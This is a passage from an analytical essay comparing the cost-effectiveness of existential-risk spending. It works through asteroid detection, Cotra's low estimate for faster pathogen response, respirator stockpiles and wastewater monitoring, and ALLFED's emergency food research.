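There is very little of that room. Newberry estimates that finding any remaining large asteroids would cost about $1.2 billion. If the risk of a 10 km impact is now 1 in 150 million per century, and the 1% and 5% figures still apply, this work would cost about $36 quadrillion per basis point, roughly 1,700 times as much per basis point as the early surveys.

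Newberry's own estimate for the remaining work is much lower, at just under $1,800 per life with 10¹⁴ future people. However, he treats the 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction itself and assumes detection would remove all of it, which leaves out both the 1% and the 5%. Including them raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life. Greaves and MacAskill keep both percentages and get nearly the same figure. They concede that on the most cautious view of the future, further asteroid work does worse than bed nets.

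Donors could also fund comet searches or deflection systems. Comets more than 1 km across may pose about as much risk as the remaining asteroids of that size, but finding them would probably cost more because they spend most of their orbits too far from the Sun for telescopes to see. Donors could spend far more on deflection. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites an estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a 1 in a million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. That is $4 trillion per basis point, which is less than the early surveys cost per basis point, but only because the estimate treats every such impact as fatal to humanity. The surveys have since weakened the case for building the system, because halving a risk of 1 in 150 million would cost $600 trillion per basis point, even if every impact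 were fatal.

The search has some unmet needs. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that one observatory needed to replace two old cameras, and that a single full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office. But the programme that searches for asteroids had a budget of $41 million in 2025, about a seventh of what a funder with $300 million a year could spend.

Scientists can measure the risk from large asteroids because there are few of them, they are easy to see and they move predictably. For the same reasons, NASA could find nearly all of them for a modest sum, which leaves too little work to fund for asteroid detection to serve as a fallback. Poverty is also easy to measure, but there is so much of it left that GiveDirectly can use more money. A funder could still use the early surveys as a historical yardstick and describe another programme as "a thousand times Spaceguard",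 but the multiple would change whenever someone revised the guess of 1%.

### From asteroids to other risks

Thorstad grants that the early surveys may have been a good investment on some assumptions. He objects when longtermists conclude from a few calculations like this one that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable in general. One of his complaints is that such calculations leave out background risk, the chance that humanity dies out in some other way. People who survive an asteroid, or their descendants, could still die in a pandemic or a war.

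His correction greatly changes the asteroid estimate. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, close to what some longtermists believe about this one. It can then expect only about four more centuries, or 40 billion future lives at 10 billion per century. The early surveys saved about 13 of those lives in expectation, at more than $5 million each. If the risk is 1% per century, the cost per life is about $215,000. So the more someone worries about other risks, the less reason they have to be impressed by the estimate of fourteen cents. When Thorstad applied the same correction to a biosecurity programme, a 20% background risk made each year of life saved about 400 times more expensive.

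Thorstad acknowledges that longtermists can answer this objection by assuming that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In that case, humanity would have a long future ahead if it survived this period. The assumption is substantial, though, and asteroid surveys can't test it.

A more robust reply is to leave out future people. Newberry also estimated the surveys' cost-effectiveness as protection against asteroids of 1 to 10 km, which might kill a quarter of the world's population. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of impact, 1.9 billion deaths and a 5% chance of preventing them, spending $600 million would save an expected 19,000 lives, at about $31,600 each. Government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million. The 5% is still a guess, but it would have to be nearly 300 times too high before the surveys cost more than that per life saved. The result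 also doesn't depend on background risk in later centuries. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* extends the argument to other dangers and concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risk.

This reply supports a lot of spending, but it does not show that other programmes are as good as the surveys were. Greaves herself seems to accept that there is a gap. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, which she wrote with Tarsney, distinguishes the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind, and reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

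The best answer to Thorstad on this point is that other risks may be so much larger that programmes to reduce them need not resemble asteroid detection. A $1 billion programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing one basis point of risk, and otherwise no effect, would cost $1 trillion per expected basis point removed. That is about a twentieth of what the early surveys cost on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. A funder can therefore know far less about such a programme than about asteroid detection and still have good reason to prefer it.

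The argument seems right, but it depends on the assumption that a project that doesn't help has no effect. That is reasonable for a telescope, which can hardly make an asteroid impact more likely. But people who know pathogen or AI research well disagree about whether some projects lower the risk or raise it, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping is worth nothing if the chance of doing equal harm is just as high.

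## Research on faster responses to new pathogens: a deliberately low estimate

Open Philanthropy had a large fortune to give away and wanted to know whether any work on existential risk could absorb it. Asteroid detection could never use that much. In 80,000 Hours' January 2021 podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said she had looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism" and settled on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. She put its cost at $200 trillion per world saved, a high figure because she intended a low estimate of what money can do.

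The foundation divided its giving between what it called worldviews, which focused on protecting the long-term future, helping people alive now and helping animals. Staff were confident that they could spend the whole fortune on helping people alive now, since they could always give cash to the very poor. They were less sure about longtermist giving, where they worked on problems that few others did and were finding fewer good grants than they wanted. There was little reason to double the longtermist budget if the extra money would achieve nothing.

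### The last dollar

Each dollar a funder spends today leaves one dollar less to spend at the end, so the cost of spending it is whatever that last dollar would have bought. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted its grants to do more good per dollar than its last dollar would, and would save the money otherwise.

Suppose a funder will give away $1 billion in total and knows of four projects. The projects and their prices are invented.

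| Project | Money it can use | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inspections | $100 million | $200 million |
| Air-filter trials | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Vaccine factories | $800 million | $5 billion |
| General pathogen research | Tens of billions | $20 billion |

The funder pays for all the inspections and trials and spends its last $600 million on the factories, where risk reduction costs $5 billion per basis point. It should therefore fund a new project at $3 billion per basis point, building slightly fewer factories, and refuse one at $8 billion. This holds even if nobody can start on the factories for ten years, because the funder can keep the $600 million until then.

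If the fortune grows to $3 billion, the funder can pay for the first three projects and have $1.8 billion left for general research. Its last dollar now reduces risk at a cost of $20 billion per basis point, so it should accept the project at $8 billion per basis point that it would have refused before. However rich the funder becomes, its last dollar will do at least as much good as general research does, until general research can't use more money either. Cotra wanted a very large programme for this reason. GiveDirectly already set such a lower limit for spending on people alive now.

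No real funder has a list like this, and Cotra's colleagues were trying to do without one. One of them was building a model for giving to people alive now, in which the foundation's investments grow by a fixed percentage each year while good opportunities shrink by another. Under such a model, the best plan is to give away a constant share of the fortune every year. Cotra did not expect a constant share to suit the longtermist side, because she thought the best opportunities in AI safety would come roughly five to ten years before AI transformed the world. Later events could erase the effects of earlier grants, and closer to the transformation there might be so much other money that the foundation's would matter less. So she set timing aside and asked only how good the last dollar would be.

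### Why pathogens

Cotra thought that AI was probably the bigger problem and that work on it was more cost-effective at the time. But the field was small and much of the work was thinking, which is cheap, so it was not clear in 2021 that anyone could spend billions of dollars on it. Biological research is expensive, and many scientists already had the skills to do what the foundation wanted. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested carbon offsets or solar subsidies instead. Cotra replied that the foundation had looked into climate change and found it substantially less good, from a longtermist point of view, than work on AI or biosecurity.

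Developing a vaccine or an antiviral drug for a new pathogen and starting to distribute it took several months to a year. Cotra thought that heavy spending on many approaches could cut this to a month or a few weeks. One approach was to develop and stockpile broad-spectrum vaccines, which target a feature shared by a whole family of viruses. A vaccine that worked against every kind of flu might also work against a flu virus engineered to be more deadly. Another approach was to equip people to sequence a virus where the first patient fell ill, and then predict the shapes of its proteins with software such as AlphaFold. Chemists could use those shapes to guess which molecules would bind to the virus, which would save some of the trial and error in finding a drug.

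There are enough large projects to fund. When Young asked for a baseline ten months later, one answer was a $3.5 billion vaccine programme run by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Another commenter pointed to a $65 billion pandemic plan proposed by the Biden administration, and thought philanthropists could pay for parts of it if Congress did not. At Cotra's price, $3.5 billion would reduce existential risk by about a sixth of a basis point, and $65 billion would reduce it by a little over three basis points.

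Cotra said that work on vaccine manufacturing seemed like a good goal to almost everyone, that a funder could track its progress, and that established experts could guide it. She said that a funder paying newcomers to study machine learning, in the hope that they would do safety research, had no such experts to rely on and could more easily fool itself.

### From time gained to risk removed

Cotra assumed that humanity would eventually learn to respond quickly to new pathogens even without the foundation's money, and that the money would bring this ability forward by several months or a year. If the ability arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme would remove some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens and make no difference after 2041.

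The risk removed is therefore the time gained, multiplied by the yearly risk and by the share of that risk that a fast response would prevent. Cotra did not give her figures for these. She said only that the calculation came to billions of dollars for a small fraction of a world saved, which she had scaled up to a cost per whole world saved.

Suppose the programme costs $10 billion, gains one year and would prevent half of that year's risk. To match Cotra's price, it would have to remove half a basis point of risk, so the yearly risk would have to be one basis point, or about 1% per century. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% per century would get a price ten times as high. If the programme gained three months instead of a year, the price would be four times as high.

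Cotra called the estimate "conservative" because the foundation would probably spread its money over several areas, including AI, and so do better than it would with pathogens alone. That is a reason to think the programme does less good per dollar than the foundation's real last dollar would, but not that she was pessimistic about the programme itself. The "low uncertainty" she wanted was about whether the foundation could spend the money. GiveDirectly's place at the bottom of the other list is much better supported, because researchers have observed what people do with the cash.

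It also isn't obvious that the returns would be roughly constant, as she hoped. Returns on stockpiles probably come close, since doubling the number of doses roughly doubles both the cost and the number of people protected. But if $10 billion of research brings a discovery forward by a year, a second $10 billion is unlikely to bring it forward by another whole year.

The value of a donated dollar would also change over time, because donors can save less time if governments or drug companies speed up vaccine development themselves. The number of days between the discovery of a virus and the first vaccine doses is a good intermediate outcome for a funder to measure. But if that number fell from 300 to 30, the funder would still have to guess how far it would have fallen without its money.

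### $25,000 a life, or $2

A basis point is one ten-thousandth, so $200 trillion per world saved is $20 billion per basis point. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the early asteroid surveys cost about a thousand times as much per basis point. Cotra compared the $200 trillion to everyone in the world working on this one problem for about 18 months, and thought that was a good price for saving the world.

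The pathogen programme looks less cost-effective if we count only people alive now. With a world population of 8 billion, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so the programme costs roughly five to eight times as much per life.

Linchuan Zhang, who calculated the figure of $25,000 per life saved in 2021, thought the programme would probably still be slightly better than GiveDirectly, even counting only present lives. That was about right at the time. GiveWell usually assigns 100 units of value to saving a life, so $25,000 per life works out to 0.004 units per dollar, compared with GiveWell's estimate for cash of 0.0033 at the time. On GiveWell's newer estimate for Rwanda, cash does nearly three times as much good per dollar as the pathogen programme.

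These comparisons are rough. The top charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, and this makes the pathogen programme look better than it should. But the $25,000 figure leaves out everyone whom faster vaccines would save in pandemics that humanity survives. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and a fast response would halve the deaths. Having that response a year sooner would then save 200,000 lives in expectation. The $10 billion programme already saves 400,000 expected lives by preventing extinction, so the cost per life falls from $25,000 to about $17,000, which is still higher than the top charities' cost per life.

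Counting future people changes the answer far more. The table keeps the price at $20 billion per basis point and varies only which people count and how long humanity can expect to last.

| Who counts | Expected lives at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | $25,000 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 48 billion | $4,200 |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk every century | 1 trillion | $200 |
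| Future people too, on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure | 100 trillion | $2 |

The programme is about as good as GiveWell's top charities in the second row and more than a thousand times better in the last. Better evidence about vaccines could raise or lower all four prices together, but it could not help a donor choose between the rows.

The second row applies Thorstad's correction for background risk. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward* concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Cotra and her colleagues similarly thought that the argument for putting existential risk first depended on a good chance of a large and much safer civilisation, probably spread over several star systems.

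A higher yearly risk from pathogens makes each basis point of risk reduction cheaper, because the programme can remove more risk in the year gained. But if the risk stays high forever, humanity has a shorter future and each basis point is worth less. If pathogens were the only danger and never became less dangerous, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and a donor would have about as much reason to fund the programme in a very dangerous world as in a fairly safe one. Cotra's model partly avoids this problem by assuming that people will eventually be able to stop new pathogens quickly, but it doesn't cover the other risks.

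Some donors care about the long-term future but see no value in creating extra happy people. In a forum discussion of the interview (Eevee, 2021), the commenter MichaelA objected that Cotra had used "existential risk" to mean extinction. He argued that a person who doesn't value creating happy people has much less reason to worry about extinction but nearly as much reason to worry about a permanent dystopia. Such a donor would be back near the top row of the table, since faster vaccines do little to prevent a dystopia.

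### What a floor is good for

Zhang came across the $200 trillion figure while trying to work out how much a funder should pay for a basis point. He took it to imply a funding bar of $20 billion per basis point, which baffled him because it was about 200 times the price at which he felt comfortable recommending grants and did not seem to match what Open Philanthropy was funding.

A commenter replied that Cotra's estimate covered a single programme, chosen because it was robust and could absorb a lot of money, and that she was surely more optimistic about the foundation's other options. Zhang accepted this but asked what use a lower bound was. He said a funder deciding which grants to make would rather have a tight upper bound on how much good its last dollar can do, because it can then safely fund anything better.

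The invented list shows that he was right about this. A funder that knows only the bottom row can refuse any project that costs more than $20 billion per basis point, but it cannot tell whether to accept one at $8 billion. It should accept if it has $3 billion to give and refuse if it has $1 billion. To decide, it needs the best available estimate of where on the list its money will run out, even if that estimate is less certain than the floor.

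Another commenter thought Zhang was confusing the world's value with what a funder should expect to pay. People rarely spend close to the most they would be willing to spend on healthcare, for example, and a foundation with perhaps $50 billion would not give more each year just because the world had become more valuable. Zhang replied that a funder who values the world at $200 trillion should keep buying until a basis point costs $20 billion. That would follow if the $200 trillion were a valuation, but Cotra had estimated a cost. A funder might value the world at far more than $200 trillion and still refuse to pay $20 billion for a basis point, because it had spent its whole budget on cheaper ones. Zhang and the commenter eventually agreed that the question was how to spend a limited budget.

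The commenter who had explained the figure still used it to argue that the next dollar should go to existential risk, because even at $20 billion per basis point such work was far better than GiveWell's charities. Zhang cited the $25,000 per life in reply. He said he would choose the pathogen programme himself, but only because he cared about the long-term future, which he called a claim about values and not about evidence. The commenter then made a narrower claim, that people who already think the long-term future matters a great deal should also accept that at least $10 billion could do a lot of good there.

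That is close to what Cotra had set out to show. She wanted to know whether the longtermist side could use all the money if it had to, and for that a floor is enough. It can also serve as a fallback, at least for a funder who trusts the estimate of risk behind it. It had no effect on the foundation's immediate plans, because the shortage at the time was of suitable people to fund. (Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation, went on to discuss "money pits", other cost-effective ways to absorb a lot of money, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*.)

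By the time of the interview, Cotra had started the kind of estimate Zhang wanted. She planned to consider ten programmes, mostly in AI, that could each take a tenth of the money, and to make a best guess instead of a cautious one. About a week later, Cotra (2021) wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, that she was trying to work out how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" would remove. Neither the result nor the earlier pathogen model appears to be public.

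Without one, nobody outside the foundation can substitute their own inputs or update the price. MichaelStJules, a commenter on the interview, had asked for estimates that also included the chance of doing harm. Research on features shared by whole families of viruses might help someone deliberately make one of them more dangerous, and Cotra mentioned no allowance for this. She also had few colleagues to debate the numbers with. When GiveWell faced an uncertain judgement, she said, about ten researchers would debate it, and GiveWell would publish all their figures and use the median. Open Philanthropy had two or three people who thought about biosecurity, and only one who knew it in depth.

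## Respirator stockpiles and pathogen monitoring: measurable equipment, uncertain risk

By 2025 Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had given away hundreds of millions of dollars. Its head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, had a plan that put vaccines last, which he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours and in a written version, *The Four Pillars*. He worries mainly that vaccines take too long. The Omicron variant of COVID infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks, while developers aim to have a vaccine ready in 100 days. In the meantime, Snyder-Beattie wants to keep people alive and power stations running with equipment that should work against a pathogen nobody has seen before.

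A funder can count this equipment, test it and find out what it costs, but estimating how much it lowers the risk of extinction is much harder.

### The four pillars

The four pillars are, in order, protective equipment (mainly masks), buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. An attacker can engineer a virus to get past a particular vaccine. Researchers in Australia did this by accident when they added a single gene to mousepox, and the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. But a virus still has to enter the body to do harm, and a good filter stops it whatever genes it carries.

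People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can do that fairly safely by keeping apart. Keeping apart would protect them less from mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. These might survive in soil and dust and blow in through an open window, and most immune systems would probably fail to recognise them.

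Snyder-Beattie suggests protecting homes by pumping air in through filters, which people might make from household insulation, or by filling rooms with glycol vapour, which is used in theatrical fog. Researchers who tried the vapour in military barracks in the 1940s cut airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in an ordinary building, where air moves in and out. When he gave the interview, nobody was testing these methods full time, and the written plan budgets only $5 million to $10 million a year for them.

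Snyder-Beattie thought the first three pillars might give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Up to half of that money would buy 30 million respirators for essential workers in the United States, and monitoring would cost up to $100 million a year.

### A ten-dollar mask

He has in mind elastomeric respirators, which are reusable silicone or rubber masks with replaceable filters. The table gives the plan's comparison of these masks with other equipment. A protection factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air.

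| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

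Protection multiplies when two people both wear respirators. Suppose an infected person breathes out a million particles that would otherwise reach a colleague's lungs. The first respirator lets out 10,000 of them and the second lets in 100 of those, so together they cut exposure by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe out. But some respirators have a valve that releases the wearer's breath unfiltered, which reduces the factor to 100. The factor is also 100 against mirror bacteria that blow in from the soil, because they pass through only one respirator.

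Taking the mask off for a short time loses most of the protection. If a worker removes it in contaminated air for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, they breathe in during those minutes 5% of what they would have breathed in over the whole shift without a mask. The rest of the shift adds just under 1%, so their protection factor for the day is about 17. This is why the plan needs clean rooms as well as masks.

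Wiblin, who had also interviewed Cotra, paid about $50 for his respirator. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that using food-grade silicone, fitting one filter instead of two, and making far more of them would cut the price to $10. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than $5. A $10 mask that lasts 20 years in storage costs 50 cents per person per year. Tests so far suggest it would last that long, but the written plan specifies only "more than 10" years, and a 10-year life would double the yearly cost.

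Storage life matters because the US national stockpile held expired products when demand surged in early 2020, as a manager from 3M told a National Academies workshop. The stockpile was also far too small. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares the 540 million N95 masks in the stockpile in 2022 with about 50 million essential workers. At one mask a day, that is about 11 days' supply. Protecting those workers for six months would take about 9 billion N95s, costing at least $4.5 billion, or 50 million reusable elastomeric respirators, costing $500 million at $10 each.

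### Looking for new viruses in sewage

In 2021 researchers proposed a global Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor the genetic material in wastewater and waterways and warn when something unfamiliar was spreading. Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR tests, which look for one known genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares this to searching a document for a particular word. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a virus that nobody knew to look for. Snyder-Beattie is especially worried about something like an airborne HIV, which could infect most of the world before anyone fell seriously ill.

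The team that took up the proposal now calls itself SecureBio Detection. By March 2026, it and its partners had detected measles 21 times, according to SecureBio (2026). The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. The team also found a mumps strain that only foreign vaccines contain, downstream of an international airport, and concluded that someone had probably been vaccinated shortly before flying in.

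These results are impressive, but SecureBio does not yet know how many measles cases it missed. Measles is a familiar virus, and an engineered one might be harder to recognise. In 2025 a reader asked the Nucleic Acid Observatory whether it had tested itself by having someone secretly add engineered DNA to the wastewater. It replied that it hoped to do something similar later that year, starting with simulated data.

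Any one virus makes up very little of the genetic material in sewage, so the team has to sequence a lot of it. By 2025 sequencing cost less than $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what the team had estimated two years earlier. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported that Open Philanthropy gave $3.03 million for a year of larger-scale sequencing, plus $400,000 for better methods and an emergency reserve. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the system could detect a new virus before 1% of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good".

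His target is 0.1%. Detecting a virus at a tenth of the prevalence takes about ten times as much sequencing, or very roughly $30 million a year. The extra money buys ten days of warning if infections double every three days, and about 100 days if they double every month. The system is therefore most useful against slow, silent pathogens, and Snyder-Beattie thinks more traditional methods would be better at containing a fast outbreak.

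The team can also gain time by working faster. Its fastest time so far from taking a sample to notifying health officials is seven days. Infections that double every three days would grow fivefold in that time. SecureBio thinks it could eventually cut this to three days with much more money.

A funder can measure all of these things and still know little about how many lives they save. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center, few researchers have rigorously studied whether wastewater monitoring is cost-effective, and scientists still do not fully understand how the signal in the water relates to the number of people infected.

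### How much risk must the masks remove?

A mask for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion at $10 each. Linchuan Zhang was comfortable recommending grants at about $100 million per basis point of risk removed, at which the masks would have to remove 34 basis points to break even. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3% within our lifetimes, or 100 to 300 basis points, so the masks would have to remove 11–34% of that risk. At $20 billion per basis point, Cotra's deliberately low estimate of how much risk spending can remove, they would need to remove only 0.17 of a basis point.

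This calculation overstates the masks' benefit, because masks that last 20 years give no protection after that. If "our lifetimes" means about 60 years and the risk is the same every year, only 33 to 100 basis points of risk fall within the masks' 20-year life. To break even at $100 million per basis point, the masks would have to remove at least a third of that risk. If it is only 33 basis points, even perfect masks would fall just short.

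The first masks are probably worth much more than the last. Estimates of how many people would have to leave home to keep American infrastructure running range from 12 million to 45 million. Suppose that masks for 30 million of these workers, at $300 million, remove 24 basis points of risk, and masks for everyone else, at $3.1 billion, remove another 10. The workers' masks then cost $12.5 million per basis point, and the rest cost $310 million. A funder willing to pay up to Zhang's price should buy only the workers' masks, even though the whole stockpile exactly breaks even at that price. However, Snyder-Beattie sees a large benefit in covering everyone, partly because officials could never get a limited supply to exactly the right people.

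Wiblin said that Snyder-Beattie's team expects the full plan to cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Half of the risk over 20 years is 17 to 50 basis points. If $1 billion bought that reduction, the price would be $20 million to $60 million per basis point, hundreds of times better than Cotra's figure. Monitoring for 20 years could add $2 billion and raise the price to between $60 million and $180 million. These prices are attractive, but the people who designed the plan also estimated how much it would reduce the risk, and nobody has tested most of the plan.

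By Snyder-Beattie's own estimates, some cheaper work has already achieved more. He used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1–2%. He thinks scientists have since cut it by a factor of two to four, largely by agreeing not to build any. That would be a reduction of at least 50 basis points. But a funder could spend another $3 billion on masks, and could hardly spend that much on persuading scientists who already agree.

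### Three ways to estimate the risk

Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% is a personal judgement. Eight years earlier, he and Millett had published some much lower figures in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which estimated the risk in three ways.

One analysis began with an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Nobody had checked whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities.

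Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second method starts from a detailed study of research on dangerous pathogens. The study put the yearly chance of an American laboratory accident causing a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

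The third estimate comes from extrapolating from past attacks and wars. In the records of chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for even the largest attacks, about one in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size leads to extinction, the yearly extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gives about 1 in 2 million.

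Millett and Snyder-Beattie then considered bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to international standards, which they thought would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected such measures to prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would reduce extinction risk by only 1% in relative terms, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. The last column below converts their results into a price per basis point.

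| Method | Risk per century, in basis points | Cost per life-year | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5–200 | $0.125–$5 | $125 billion–$5 trillion |
| Laboratory research | 0.016–0.8 | $31–$1,600 | $31 trillion–$1.6 quadrillion |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.5–1.4 | $18–$50 | $18 trillion–$50 trillion |

The highest estimate of the risk is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Even the best result, 12.5 cents per year of life, works out at $125 billion per basis point, about six times Cotra's price. The cost per year of life is so low because Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 10¹⁶ future life-years, equivalent to a population of 10 billion lasting another million years. This biosecurity programme looked far more expensive once Thorstad allowed for background risk.

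They also tried discounting future benefits by 5% a year, which gives the distant future almost no weight. A life-year then costs between $1,300 and $52,000 if the survey is right, but at least $190,000 under either of the other methods. Rich countries typically pay up to about $100,000 for a year of healthy life, so the programme falls within that limit only if the survey is right.

The same estimates are unfavorable to a mask stockpile. At $100 million per basis point, the masks can break even only near the top of the survey's range, where they would have to remove about 85% of the risk over 20 years. At $20 billion per basis point, they need to remove 0.17 of a basis point, and they do well on the survey's figures. But the 20-year risk is at most 0.28 of a basis point when estimated from past attacks and wars, and at most 0.16 on the laboratory method. On the laboratory method, then, even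 masks that worked perfectly would not break even.

Snyder-Beattie could reasonably reply that the low estimates leave out the main danger. He and Millett warned in 2017 that estimates based on the historical record ignore technology that could make biological weapons much easier to build. One researcher made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, and Snyder-Beattie worries that AI will give attackers expert help. These are good reasons to think the risk is higher than the record suggests, but they do not show whether it is 3% or 0.03%. The case for masks as a way to prevent extinction depends on that difference.

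### Ordinary pandemics and government money

A government does not need to settle that question to justify a stockpile. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID has a 50% chance of occurring within 25 years, which implies a 43% chance within 20. If a government values a life at $9 million, a $3.4 billion stockpile pays for itself by saving about 380 lives in expectation, or about 890 if the pandemic comes within those 20 years. COVID killed more than a million Americans, so saving 890 lives in a similar pandemic should not be difficult.

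The standard is much higher for a donor who could save a life for $5,000 through GiveWell's top charities. To match that, the masks would have to save 680,000 lives in expectation, or about 1.6 million if the pandemic comes, which is more Americans than COVID killed. So a donor, unlike a government, needs the argument that the masks reduce the risk of extinction.

People would also have to wear the masks. Snyder-Beattie thinks COVID was not deadly enough to make people take drastic measures, but they would take great care if infection meant certain death. He may be right, but no one can test this. Funders can test comfort and fit much more easily. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not worn a respirator for a full working week. He says the model he showed Wiblin fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt, which would leave 3 million of 30 million workers without a good seal.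 He also warned that Wiblin's beard would be a problem. The CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* recommends that employers store the models their staff have already been fitted for, but a charity that leaves masks on strangers' doorsteps cannot do this.

Under the plan, critical workers would have their masks within 24 hours, which seems achievable if the roads are open and the delivery companies are working. Snyder-Beattie admits that the plan might fail in a nuclear war followed by a biological attack, which is how the Soviet Union intended to use its weapons.

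Despite these problems, a stockpile seems unlikely to raise the risk, because silicone masks would not help an attacker as research on vaccines or pathogens might. Another advantage, which cash also had in the Rwandan trial, is that a donor can buy masks in any quantity.

The value of donating respirators is less stable, because a government could buy the whole stockpile in one budget. When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, the only large order he knew of was from the US Department of Defense. In *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the government to add reusable respirators to the national stockpile. If it bought one for everybody, a donor's extra masks would be worth very little. Governments are already paying for more monitoring. Barron reports in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*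 that dozens of countries now test wastewater. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) reports that Britain announced another £3 million in September 2026 for a programme that can test one sample for many pathogens. That is about as much as Open Philanthropy granted for a year of sequencing.

A donor might do better by campaigning for the government purchase. With $10 million, they could buy a million masks or pay for a campaign to persuade Congress to buy 340 million. If the campaign raised the chance of that purchase by five percentage points, it would add 17 million masks on average. Because both options lead to the same equipment, the donor can compare them by the number of masks without knowing the risk of extinction. They would need an estimate of that risk to compare masks with an asteroid telescope.

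## Emergency food research: one candidate compared directly with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares two very different programmes, research on emergency food and AI safety work, by estimating how much of humanity's future a dollar spent on each protects. It found that the next dollar would very probably protect more if spent on food research. Three of the four authors have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that does this research and could gain from the result.

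### Food without much sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could send up enough smoke to block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about six months of food. By one estimate, which assumes no aid or migration, about 90% of the people who survived the war would die afterward. Governments could store more, but five years of food for everyone would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now.

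ALLFED wants governments to know in advance how to produce food in such conditions. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade* (2024) models a combination of cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouses, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Most of the world's industry would still be working after such a war, so engineers could convert some of it to make food.

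Nobody has shown that these foods would arrive in time. ALLFED's research suggests that greenhouses could meet at best a third of the world's food needs within a year, and people can eat only a limited amount of seaweed. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that if farming failed completely, industrial foods might replace it before food stocks ran out, but that this is "by no means guaranteed".

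### Two sets of guesses

Denkenberger and Sandberg each put their own inputs into the same model. It calculates the benefit of the research by multiplying four inputs: the yearly chance of a disaster, the number of years the research stays useful, the share of humanity's future that the disaster would destroy, and the share of that loss that the research would prevent. The table gives the average value of each input.

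| Input | Denkenberger's model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years it stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the future lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
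| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |

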